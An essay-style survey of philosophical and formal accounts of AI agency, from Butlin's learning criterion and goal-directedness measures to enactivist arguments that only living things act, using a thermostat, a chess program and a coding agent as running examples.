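*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that action is behaviour governed by thought. Dretske's theory applies to a bird that pecks at red pellets and finds that they taste good. The bird's visual system already enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and learning connects that state to pecking because the state correlates with the presence of red pellets. For Dretske, the state has become something like a belief that there are red pellets ahead, and the pecking is an action. A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with low temperatures, but its makers wired that state to the heating, so the thermostat has learned nothing and does not act.

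Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions still admit too many systems. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, sorted pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, it gave each category a probability for each picture, and an algorithm then adjusted its parameters to make the correct label more probable. A pattern inside the network came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and came to produce the output "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but it only performs a function, as the heart does, and doesn't pursue a goal.

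Butlin contrasts it with DQN, a system from 2015 that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. Nobody gave DQN the correct move. It had to find moves that led to points, including moves that earned nothing themselves. For each situation s and action a it kept an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect, and after each move the learning algorithm shifted that estimate in the direction of

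R + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action available there, and γ discounts later rewards.

Suppose a learner has to open a file before it can correct it, and only the correction earns a reward, which is 1. Let γ be 0.9, let all estimates start at zero, and let each estimate change by the full amount the formula gives. On the first attempt, opening the file gives 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so its estimate stays at zero. The correction gives 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so its estimate rises to 1. On the second attempt, opening the file gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The learner now gives a high value to opening the file, which has never earned a reward itself, because it makes the correction possible.

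Butlin holds that something is an agent if and only if at least some of its outputs depend on its inputs, and it came to respond this way through a process that involves learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. To be sensitive to instrumental value, the process must use information about how outputs change later inputs, and must function to promote some form of feedback over a whole episode of interaction. AlexNet, an image classifier, does not meet this condition because its label for one picture does not affect which picture comes next.

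Butlin requires learning and instrumental value together. A robot whose programmers gave it an efficient route through a maze takes useful steps without having learned to, so it is not an agent. Neither is the chess program, because Butlin denies that planning is enough when programmers have supplied the model. This is awkward because the chess program looks further ahead than DQN does. Butlin mostly adopts the learning requirement from Dretske. He suggests that agents need some independence from what their designers knew, but admits that this does not fully justify the requirement. Someone who drops it can count the chess program as an agent, but then needs another reason to exclude the maze robot.

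On Butlin's criterion, whether a system is an agent depends on how it learned to produce its outputs. A trained system whose parameters are then frozen is still an agent if its outputs result from learning that was sensitive to their consequences. Engineers could also record what DQN does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second network to give the same output for each input. Butlin holds that DQN is an agent but the copy is not, even though they behave identically, because the copy's training was never sensitive to the consequences of its outputs.

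Butlin accepts consequences of this sort. He even thinks that a perfect replica of an adult human that emerged by chance from a swamp would not be an agent at first. He reasons that having a goal means being subject to a standard of success, and that such standards come from a history, as natural selection makes pumping blood the function of the heart. Readers who do not share this view of standards will probably find the verdict on the copy hard to believe.

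Butlin's later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), argues that some reinforcement learners do more than meet the minimum. DQN learned the value of each action but had no model of its effects. Other systems learn such a model and search forward through it to compare the outcomes of different actions. Butlin thinks "action for reasons" is a reasonable name for what these systems do, because they act on facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals.

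Dung replies in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that philosophers usually mean more by acting for reasons than calculating possible outcomes. A person's brain also calculates possible outcomes when it controls a movement, but she can neither reflect on these calculations nor experience them, and we would not call them her reasons. Dung suggests that an agent acts for reasons only if the reasons belong to it, which may require the ability to reflect on them and then endorse or reject them. A forward search does not show that an agent has this ability.

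### Language models under Butlin's criterion

During pre-training, the text is already written, so a model's guess about one word cannot change its next input. Butlin therefore concluded in 2022 that language models that have only been pre-trained are not agents. When people use a model, a program adds each output to the model's input, so sensitivity to instrumental value would be useful, but pre-training could not have produced that sensitivity.

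Butlin reached a more favourable verdict in a 2024 paper, according to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides that compares the paper with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's. A chatbot without fine-tuning is now a borderline case, depending on whether its ability to pick up a task from the text it is given is systematic enough to count as learning. Chatbots fine-tuned with reinforcement learning qualify, with the reservation that their training scored answers to single prompts and not whole conversations. The agents in the simulated town of Smallville qualify because their memories, reflections and stored goals let them learn which outputs are useful. Butlin's clearest case is Reflexion, a design in which a language agent evaluates each attempt and uses the evaluation in its next attempt.

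The coding agent has a good claim to be an agent on this view if its training included multi-step programming tasks that were scored at the end. The training need not work like DQN's, because Butlin also accepts a simpler method, Monte Carlo control, in which the system records how much reward followed each action over many complete attempts and then favours the actions that did best. The system never represents where its actions lead, but their consequences still affect what it learns.

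Butlin thinks a state must do more than cause behaviour to count as a desire. According to the slides, he uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who has a state that makes him turn on any radio he finds. Radioman sees nothing good in doing so, and the state has no connection with anything else he cares about. Butlin thinks a desire must figure in practical reasoning, which succeeds or fails by how well the chosen action serves an objective. The agent must also acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together. He doubts that existing language agents meet these conditions, and says that whether a model trained to predict text has learned practical reasoning is an empirical question. So Butlin grants many language agents minimal agency but probably not what the standard theory of action requires, while Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini grant them both.

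### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set history aside and turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation about behaviour. A "device" description of a system states which output follows which input. An "agent" description names a goal and predicts whatever would serve it. The observer works out how probable each kind of description makes the observed outputs and applies Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. If the two kinds start out equally likely, the result is

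P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the candidate goals, and M_d is its probability averaged over all the candidate input-output rules. These averages are weighted. In one version, each extra bit needed to write a rule down halves its weight, so a long list of special cases counts for very little.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot makes five moves, each left or right. The agent hypothesis, that it is heading for a charger, gives each move it made a probability of 0.9. The device hypothesis, that it moves at random, gives each move a probability of 0.5. The five moves together then have a probability of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 under the agent hypothesis and 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031 under the device hypothesis, a ratio of about 19. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the robot is an agent rises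 from 0.5 to about 0.95.

Now suppose that all five moves were to the right. The rule "go right, with an occasional slip" also gives each move a probability of 0.9. If this rule is the device hypothesis, the ratio is 1 and the probability that the robot is an agent falls back to 0.5, although the robot has done nothing different. If the observer gives "go right" a tenth of the weight and random movement the rest, M_d is 0.1 × 0.59 + 0.9 × 0.031 ≈ 0.087 and the probability is 0.87. More moves to the right would not show whether the robot is heading for the charger or following the rule, so the observer has to put the charger on the left and watch again.

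The method explains why thermostats seem hard to classify. "If the temperature is below the set value, start heating" is about as long as "keep the temperature close to the set value", so neither description has an advantage. A falling stone is easier to classify, because Newton's laws predict its path directly, while saying that it wants to reach the ground leaves its parabolic path to be explained. Orseau and colleagues give an example at the other extreme, the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which proposes moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas the goal of winning at Go is easy to state. A system that only reacts to the board can therefore still be easier to describe as an agent.

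List treated the chess program as a weaker candidate for agency because a compact rule describes it, without explaining why compactness should matter. Orseau and colleagues give a reason: a short description is less likely to fit the behaviour by luck. But they also point out that adding a program that works out what would serve the goal turns any agent description into a device description. The chess program is more or less such a device. The added program has a fixed length, so if only length counts, the agent description can be shorter than the device description by at most that length. They suggest also penalising rules that take a long time to compute, which reduces the problem but makes the verdict depend partly on how much computation the observer can do.

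In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, which were the candidate goals. Each candidate device was a rule that determined the next move from the previous move and the kind of square ahead. There are roughly 10¹⁴ such rules, including one that follows the walls. The method classified some paths as the work of a device and others as the work of an agent. A triangle that changed its goal halfway still counted as an agent if such changes were rare. The worry that language models are too unstable to have goals can therefore be stated more exactly, as a question of how often a system can switch goals before a list of its reactions predicts its behaviour better than any series of goals.

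### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues, who consider only what a system actually does, could classify a rock that happens to block a pipe as an agent. The rock's position is ideal for stopping the water, but the rock is not trying to stop anything and would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

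They illustrate the definition with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and otherwise slides to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it goes right, and 0.3 if it goes left. Going left becomes the better choice if an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only one time in ten, or leaves the cheese where it was and makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side. In either case, a mouse that pursues the cheese should switch to going left once it has had enough trials to notice the change, while a mouse that goes right out of habit should keep going right.

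Kenton and colleagues add variables to causal models for how the world works, such as how slippery the ice is, and for the mouse's decision rule. If changing the ice changes the decision rule, the experimenter draws an arrow from the ice variable to the rule variable. A pattern of such arrows shows which variables are decisions and what those decisions aim at. Their algorithm can in principle find the agents in a system without anyone specifying them beforehand.

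According to Kenton and colleagues, a thermostat is not an agent by itself. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent because training in a different environment would produce a different policy, but the finished policy generally is not, because it can no longer adapt.

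Kenton and colleagues agree with Butlin that training explains why a system behaves as it does, but they draw the opposite conclusion. Butlin infers that a trained system still acts once it is frozen, because its outputs have the right causes. Kenton and colleagues infer that simple systems derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, which is close to the view that artefacts have conditioned agency. But it does not follow that a trained system acts on its makers' behalf, and a training process can run for weeks without anyone deciding what the system should learn next.

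The coding agent may pass this test even though its parameters are frozen. Suppose an engineer changes the tool loop so that the usual editing command alters only a temporary copy of the file. The next test run fails, the failure is added to the model's input, and the model may then try a different command. If so, the agent has changed its behaviour within a single task because the effects of its actions changed. One could object that the model has followed a single fixed policy that takes the whole text as input and responds differently to different texts. Both descriptions are accurate, so whether the agent passes depends on what counts as a change of policy.

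### Putting a number on goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a quantity that can be higher or lower. Suppose that an observer wants to know how strongly a system pursues a certain outcome. She imagines systems that pursue it with every possible degree of success, from the best that anyone could do to the worst, and that are otherwise as random as possible. The randomness ensures that each imagined system embodies only the goal and a level of skill. She then finds the one that best predicts the real system and compares it with blind guessing:

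MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π_U(d | x) − log (1/n) ) ].

Here π is the real system's policy, U is the goal, π_U ranges over the imagined systems, d is the option taken given the input x, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all the decisions. MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness", where entropy is the measure of randomness.

In an invented example, a system choosing between two options takes the one that serves the goal 90% of the time. The imagined system that best predicts this behaviour also takes that option 90% of the time. With logarithms to base 2, its average score is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ −0.47. Random guessing scores −1, so the measured goal-directedness is the difference, about 0.53 bits. A system that always chose correctly would get 1 bit, and one that chose at random would get 0. The paper's example is a mouse that goes towards the cheese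 80% of the time, which scores 0.19 in natural logarithms, or 0.28 bits. Oddly, a mouse that avoided the cheese 80% of the time would get the same score, because the measure captures how systematically behaviour affects an outcome. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative in such cases.

As any good measure should, this one stays the same when all the values in U are doubled. It is also zero for any goal that the system's decisions cannot affect, however well the system's behaviour happens to match that goal.

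The three formal definitions disagree about thermostats because they compare the goal with different things. MacDermott and colleagues compare it only with chance, so a thermostat that always switches correctly gets nearly full marks for every decision and counts as highly goal-directed, although a one-line rule predicts it just as well. Orseau and colleagues compare the goal with such a rule and leave the thermostat undecided. Kenton and colleagues consider what the system would do if its actions had other effects, and deny that a thermostat is an agent unless we include its designers.

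MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure in a small grid world where a simulated agent walks along a cliff in the wind to reach a goal square. As they made the agent's choices more random, the score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the score for reaching it fell even for an agent that behaved perfectly, because a larger goal is easier to reach by luck. But the score stayed high when they searched over many possible goals instead of assuming the true one. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour fitted a narrower goal than the one it had been given. An observer who did not know the true goal might well have inferred the narrower one.

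A theorem in the same paper raises a similar difficulty for the coding agent. If a system's decisions affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, the system will look at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome. Suppose the coding agent's edits affect the programmer's satisfaction only through the test results. The agent will then seem at least as directed towards the test results as towards her satisfaction, even if it pursues those results only to satisfy her. To distinguish the two goals, an engineer needs a situation where the agent can achieve one without the other, such as tests that pass when the program prints the wrong month.

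### Measuring language-model agents

Applying this measure directly to a language model's text would be a mistake. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic system is perfectly goal-directed towards its own outputs, since someone can always define a goal of producing exactly those outputs. For the coding agent, the outcomes to measure are the state of the files and the results of the tests. Software is convenient for this because engineers can reset a project and rerun the agent. But the measure also requires running other policies in the same environment, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the computation may be impractical for large problems.

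A high score would not show that the goal survives in new conditions. The measure describes behaviour only in the situations that occur, so a system that pursues something correlated with the goal can look perfect until the correlation breaks. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, make a related criticism of language-model agents. They argue that these agents inherit the defects of the models inside them, including made-up facts, unpredictability and a weakness for prompts that get round their restrictions. Designers and companies presume that such systems can sustain coherent goals and adapt across contexts, as normal agents do, but Perrier and Bennett regard the defects as pathologies of agency that memory and tools do not remove.

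Made-up facts and unpredictability are different kinds of problem for the claim that an AI system pursues goals. A made-up fact is at most a false belief, and someone who acts on a false belief is still acting. Unpredictability counts against agency only when it concerns the goal. A chess program's opponent cannot predict its moves but can predict that it will try to win. If a few irrelevant words in a file make a coding agent abandon a repair for something else, that is much better evidence against a stable goal than a made-up fact or an unexpected move.

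Dung cites outcome devaluation experiments from psychology as a way to distinguish goal-directed control from habit. An animal learns to do something for a reward, which the experimenters then make unattractive, for example by letting the animal eat its fill of the food. If the animal immediately works less for the reward, the value of the outcome was guiding its behaviour, but if it carries on as before, it was acting from habit. An engineer could test the coding agent in a similar way by telling it, halfway through the repair, that the company is deleting the invoicing program that evening. An agent whose edits depend on the value of a working program should stop or ask what to do. A result on one task would show little, but a pattern over many tasks would bear directly on Perrier and Bennett's claim. It would also address the gap in Mazeika and colleagues' results, which measured models'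 answers but not what the models tried to bring about.

### Is agency relative to a frame?

Several of these verdicts depended on the observer's choice of which rival rules to consider, which outcome to measure, or whether to include the designers. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this dependence is unavoidable. Their definition requires an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal, and adapt its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that an observer can't settle whether a system meets any of these requirements without a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

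The boundary between a system and its surroundings is the easiest case. Someone who feels her way with a stick can count the stick as part of herself or of her surroundings. Similarly, an observer could draw the boundary of a neural network that learns a game around the whole network or around its last few layers. Facts about the system, such as which policy is best for it, can change with that choice.

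For the source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues, who say that their method depends on which variables the causal model contains. Changing the variables can change whether the method identifies an agent.

Goals are even harder to identify, because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of doing so, and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward of zero for everything is provably consistent with any behaviour. To exclude such goals as meaningless, the observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful goals.

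Adaptation poses the same problem as the coding agent above. A rule that maps each input to an output changes its output when the input changes, but the rule itself stays the same, so whether it adapts depends on which changes the observer counts.

Agency could be relative to a frame of reference and still be real, as velocity is. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, but nobody concludes that she only appears to move. If agency works the same way, "the thermostat is an agent" is incomplete, like "the passenger is moving", and would be true or false only once someone specified the frame.

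The comparison with velocity is imperfect, because physicists can convert a velocity from one frame to another and identify quantities that are the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues offer no conversion rule for agency. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a proof and an exact definition of a frame to later work. For now, two people who disagree about the coding agent because they use different frames have no procedure for comparing their answers.

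Frames for agency also differ from frames for velocity because some are plainly better than others. The train and the track serve equally well for describing motion, but a frame that gives rocks the goal of convincing people they are rocks does not help predict what a rock will do. Abel and colleagues call the observer's choices arbitrary, but their argument shows only that the observer has to choose. They suggest that predictive or explanatory power might guide the choice of frame. If so, the choice is no more arbitrary than the choice between two scientific theories, and a system that counts as an agent in every useful frame has agency in a strong sense. A sceptic who argues from frame-dependence that artefacts' agency is illusory would have to show that no defensible frame makes any artefact an agent, which Abel and colleagues do not claim.

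### Profiles and thresholds

The definitions so far concern only the pursuit of goals. Dung thinks that agency has five dimensions and that a system can have more of one and less of another. Goal-directedness, in the minimal sense, means seeking or maintaining certain states in many different situations. At a higher level, the system also calculates which action leads to the most valuable outcome. Autonomy includes independence of operation (working without someone's deliberate intervention) and independence of learning (relying more on what the system has learned than on what its designers built in). Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without help. Planning requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, as in Butlin, and increases with how far ahead the system can plan. Intentionality is acting for reasons.

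Of the three artefacts compared so far, Dung himself scores only the chess program, which he counts as minimally goal-directed. His definitions give roughly these results for all three:

| Dimension | Thermostat | Chess program | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal at most | Calculates the value of outcomes, but only in chess | Tries other steps when one fails; unclear whether it calculates the value of outcomes |
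| Autonomy | Runs unprompted, learns nothing | Waits for a move, learns nothing | Waits for a request, then runs alone; owes most of its behaviour to training |
| Efficacy | Heats a real room unaided | Changes only a game | Changes files and runs programs directly |
| Planning | None | None in Dung's sense, since its programmers wrote the search | Some, if training rewarded success over many steps |
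| Intentionality | None | None | Unsettled |

The last column differs a good deal from Dung's account of chatbots. He denies that unaugmented language models have even minimal efficacy, because they only produce text for someone else to act on, and he notes that ChatGPT does nothing until it receives a prompt. The point about efficacy does not apply to a product whose tool loop carries out commands. The point about prompts still applies to the coding agent at the start of a task, but much less during one.

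For Dung, one system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. By that rule, the chess program does not outrank the thermostat, which runs unprompted and heats a real room. The coding agent may not outrank the thermostat either, because Dung gives systems that affect only virtual environments a low score for efficacy. That score seems to reflect where engineers have installed a system more than its capacity to act. A language model gains efficacy when a company connects it to a file system, even though the model itself is unchanged.

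Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, also describe agents by profiles. Their seven capacities are representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. They leave out efficacy and reserve self-reflection for more sophisticated agents. The larger difference from Dung's account is in how the parts relate. Dung holds that all his other dimensions require goal-directedness, but that a system could have any one of them without the others. Chai and Railton think their capacities belong together because each makes the others useful. A system that represents its surroundings and values some outcomes can form expectations about its options, and it can learn when those expectations fail.

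On Chai and Railton's account, quite simple things are agents. A sponge larva has only a precursor of a nervous system, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room and starts up when it detects dust. Chai and Railton see little reason not to call either an agent, as long as people remember how limited their profiles are. A grain of sand might follow the same path as the larva, but only because the current carries it. They are more reluctant to call a motion-activated light switch an agent, since it has little more than a fixed response to a stimulus. The thermostat is closer to the switch than to the vacuum cleaner.

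van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, think that profiles leave out the most important distinction. A system with some agent-like qualities is still different in kind from an agent, and people need to know which they are dealing with. They take humans and higher animals as their models and propose a threshold that requires neither life nor consciousness. What an agent does and which goals it forms must always depend on three things: what it has learned and achieved as an individual, the ways it has of interacting with its environment, and the environment itself. Its actions must change these in turn. An agent also develops new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. For example, some octopuses find that they catch more prey when they hunt with certain fish, and may then begin to look for those fish when they go hunting.

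Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think current language models fall short because they are types of system that engineers prepare for a kind of task, not individuals. They grant that chatbots learn from conversations with people and change their behaviour to some extent, but object that people still prescribe what the chatbots learn and how. The Smallville agents do better, since each has its own memories, which shape its plans, and its actions add new ones. Park and colleagues, who built these agents, don't claim that they are genuine agents. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that one could call them genuine within the simulation, but doubt that the design would work as well in the open world, because the agents sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or made events up.

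People make errors of memory too, so it isn't obvious why such errors should count against agency. The practical argument for a threshold has a similar weakness. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggest that people could trust a language model that was an agent like us, but should keep safeguards around one that merely resembled an agent. Yet their example of an agent is a cat that pushes mugs off tables, and its owners respond by putting the mugs away. An agent can be untrustworthy, so the need for safeguards doesn't show whether a system is an agent.

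The requirement of an individual history is more useful, because it separates coding agents that look alike. On this account, an agent that starts every task with the same instructions and an empty record is only a copy of a type. It begins to have its own history if it keeps notes on a project for months and works differently because of them. Whether it also forms new goals depends on what counts as a goal. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil include plans and intentions among the things an agent develops, and by that standard the decision to correct the settings file may already qualify. If they mean goals that outlast the task, the agent would have to write them down.

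## The argument that only living things act

Measures of goal pursuit compare behaviour with a goal but leave out whether reaching the goal matters to the system. A chess program is no worse off after it loses, whereas a bacterium that finds no food dies. Enactivists, who hold that minds arise from an organism's activity in its surroundings, think this difference determines what can act. An organism has to keep producing itself, so some outcomes are good for it and others are bad. On this view, acting means regulating one's exchanges with the world according to what is good or bad for oneself. Today's digital artefacts do not produce themselves, so enactivists conclude that no outcome is good or bad for them and that they do not act, however capable they are.

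### How a bacterium comes to have norms

A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims by rotating its flagella, thin filaments on its surface. When the sugar concentration around it changes, it changes how often the flagella reverse direction, so it tends to end up where there is more sugar. It registers only whether the concentration is rising or falling, and has no map or representation of its own movement.

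The sugar a bacterium takes in feeds the chemical reactions that built it and keep rebuilding it. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes a living cell as a circle of processes. The cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only in a fluid of the right composition. A membrane, itself made of these proteins and fats, maintains that composition by controlling what enters and leaves the cell. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this self-production *autopoiesis*. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but a cell uses energy to build structures, such as enzymes and the membrane, that direct further energy into building more of them.

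The processes that keep an organism alive would each run down without the others. Enactivists call this precariousness, and they trace norms to it, meaning standards that a system can meet or fail to meet. A bacterium, for example, can fail to take in enough sugar, which is bad for it whether or not anyone is watching. The law of gravity is not a norm in this sense, because a planet cannot fail to follow it. A clock can fail, but only by the standard of people who want it to tell the time.

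Self-production alone may not be enough. Tomczyk (2024) explains in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that a system could in theory produce itself while conditions were good but have no way of compensating when they got worse. The philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore also requires adaptivity, the ability to improve one's situation when conditions threaten it, as a bacterium does when it swims away from a poison.

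### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned these ideas into a definition. They complained that the usual definitions, including Russell and Norvig's, take acting and perceiving for granted. They thought these definitions share the idea of a system doing something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment, and they drew three conditions from this.

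The individuality condition requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every system needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Barandiaran and his colleagues conclude that some systems must draw their own boundaries, as a cell does when it makes its membrane. This partly answers the claim that boundaries depend on the observer's frame.

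Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be a source of its interaction with the environment. The obvious test is whether the system supplies the energy, but a gliding bird acts although the wind carries it. Statistical influence does not work as a test either, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it follow almost the same path. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on a weaker idea, which they call modulation:

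dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q.

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations treat the system and the environment alike. The third describes the asymmetry, in which the system's own state changes some of the conditions, p, during some period T. The diver's leg muscles end her contact with the rock and put her into free fall, and from then on gravity can supply nearly all the energy. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often decides which factors are conditions and which are ordinary variables.

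The condition of normativity is that the system regulates its interaction by norms that come from its own organisation. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they serve no norm of hers, so they are not actions. Barandiaran and colleagues sort other cases in the same way:

| Case | An individual? | Source of the interaction? | By a norm of its own? | An agent? |
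|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell during passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the exchange benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tomczyk reports an objection to the kitten example by Fred Cummins, who points out that an observer can treat the mother and kitten as one system. The source of the movement is then inside the system, and all three conditions hold. Tomczyk accepts this and concludes that several overlapping systems may be agents. In *Situated Agency*, McGann (2014) raises the more radical possibility that agency is only something observers ascribe.

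The full definition describes an organisation that would meet all three conditions. An agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, makes at least one other possible, and would run down in isolation. The network also adjusts its exchanges with the environment in ways that help maintain some of those processes. Barandiaran and colleagues call such a network autonomous, meaning that it maintains itself and has its own norms, so it is independent in its goals as well as its operation. They add that a system that only optimises an externally fixed function should not serve as a model of agency.

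### The verdict on language models

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions to ChatGPT and similar systems. They concede that anyone who explains the mind as computation over representations will find it hard to deny that language models are agents. They reject that approach because it doesn't distinguish actions from other outputs.

The argument begins with the requirement that an agent be an individual. With a language model, the individual could be the text passing through it, the model itself or the hardware. The text is only material that the model transforms. The model is a fixed set of operations that its own outputs do not affect. The hardware works the same way whatever program it runs. People maintain all three, and none of them produces the others.

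Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models fail the normativity condition because nothing the models do puts them at risk. Engineers choose the error function used to train a model, and that function has no connection with the model's continued existence. Barandiaran and Almendros also point out that models can often identify their own mistakes when someone asks, but do not "realize" them otherwise. They call the models' outputs purpose-structured, because people with purposes wrote the training texts, and purpose-bound, because fine-tuning keeps the outputs within limits that people can make sense of.

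Barandiaran and Almendros judge models more favourably on asymmetry. The prompt sets the path of a model's output, as a hill does for a rolling object, but each output becomes part of the next input, so the model partly reshapes the hill as it goes. Memory and tools increase this effect. They still call the result an automaton rather than a genuine agent, because it carries out operations without human intervention but lacks individuality and norms of its own.

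The coding agent complicates this conclusion because it changes the conditions of its own interaction, much as the diver does. Its outputs determine which files it reads and which programs run. A failed test can also lead it to correct a mistake that nobody has pointed out, so the observation that models do not notice their errors is weak evidence that such a system lacks agency.

Individuality is less clear-cut too. During a task, the model produces commands only because the tool loop calls it, and the loop continues only because the model produces commands. This mutual dependence is close to what the definition requires of a network. But the coding agent does not regulate its work to keep this network going. When the tests pass, it writes its final message and the loop stops. Success therefore ends the only process the coding agent could be said to maintain, whereas finding sugar lets the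 bacterium carry on.

### Jaeger's argument from algorithmic mimicry

Jaeger similarly concludes that every program that runs on a digital computer mimics agency, and he gives three differences between programs and organisms.

The first is autopoiesis. An organism has to use energy to continue existing, and nobody gave it that goal. A program uses no energy to persist, and people can store it, erase it and load it again without affecting its performance. Jaeger infers that a program's goals always come from outside, and that it acts "on behalf of an agent, or it does not act at all". The quotation does not distinguish between conditioned and illusory agency, but Jaeger concludes that programs are tools and not agents, which suggests that he thinks their agency is illusory.

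He also argues that organisms are embodied in a way that computers are not. Engineers separate software from hardware so that one machine can run many programs, but a cell has no such division. Its genes specify the enzymes that read and copy the genes, and the enzymes get their working shapes by folding, a physical process that the genes do not specify. It is as if a computer's software continually manufactured the processor that ran it.

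The last difference is that a program works in a small world, where people have already defined all the variables and rules, however much data there is. Every problem in it has a starting state, a target state and a set of possible steps between them. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, so they have to find out what is relevant before they can solve anything. Jaeger argues that no algorithm can do this in general. To limit its search to what is relevant, it would need a criterion of relevance, but finding that criterion would take another search, which would need its own criterion.

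This contrast fits the chess program, since the rules of chess determine everything that can happen in its world, but it fits the coding agent badly. Jaeger says that nothing in a program's world is hidden from it, but the coding agent cannot see what a file contains until a command opens it, and a test may fail because of a server that no file mentions. No one listed the settings file as relevant to the invoice bug, either. The bacterium escapes Jaeger's regress because evolution gave it mechanisms that already distinguish food from poison. A trained model could escape it in the same way, through dispositions acquired in training.

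Jaeger could reply that the settings file was relevant to the programmer's task, but that nothing is relevant to the coding agent itself, because it needs nothing. That may be true, but it repeats the argument from autopoiesis. The rest of the small-world argument is that the model receives everything in a fixed vocabulary of tokens, through interfaces that people built, whereas an organism grows its own senses. But a person with a cochlear implant also hears through an interface that people built, and nobody doubts that she acts on what she hears.

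One objection is that a program might become an agent by simulating an organism. Jaeger grants that programs can imitate self-production, for example in cellular automata, which are grids whose squares change according to simple rules. But he doubts that such a simulation would be alive. He cites mathematical arguments that any simulation of an organism must be incomplete, and he stresses that simulated processes do not make the hardware they run on. If a simulated cell dies, the computer is unharmed. However, this shows only that the computer has no stake in the simulation. The simulated pattern does end, and it is not obvious why a pattern in a computer's memory could not have a stake. Jaeger relies heavily here on his claim that software is cut off from the physical world.

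### Fixed objectives and lack of interaction

Formosa and colleagues also take the bacterium as their model of basic agency. They use three criteria from Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders: interactivity, autonomy (acting without constant outside direction) and adaptability. Formosa and colleagues object that designers fix the objectives of current systems in advance. They also argue that these systems do not learn from experience in real time and only react to prompts.

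Some of this no longer describes tool-using agents. The coding agent needs a request only to start. Its parameters stay fixed, but failed tests and saved notes can change what it does next. Formosa and colleagues claim that such systems cannot adapt to new contexts, which is true of the parameters but not of the system as a whole.

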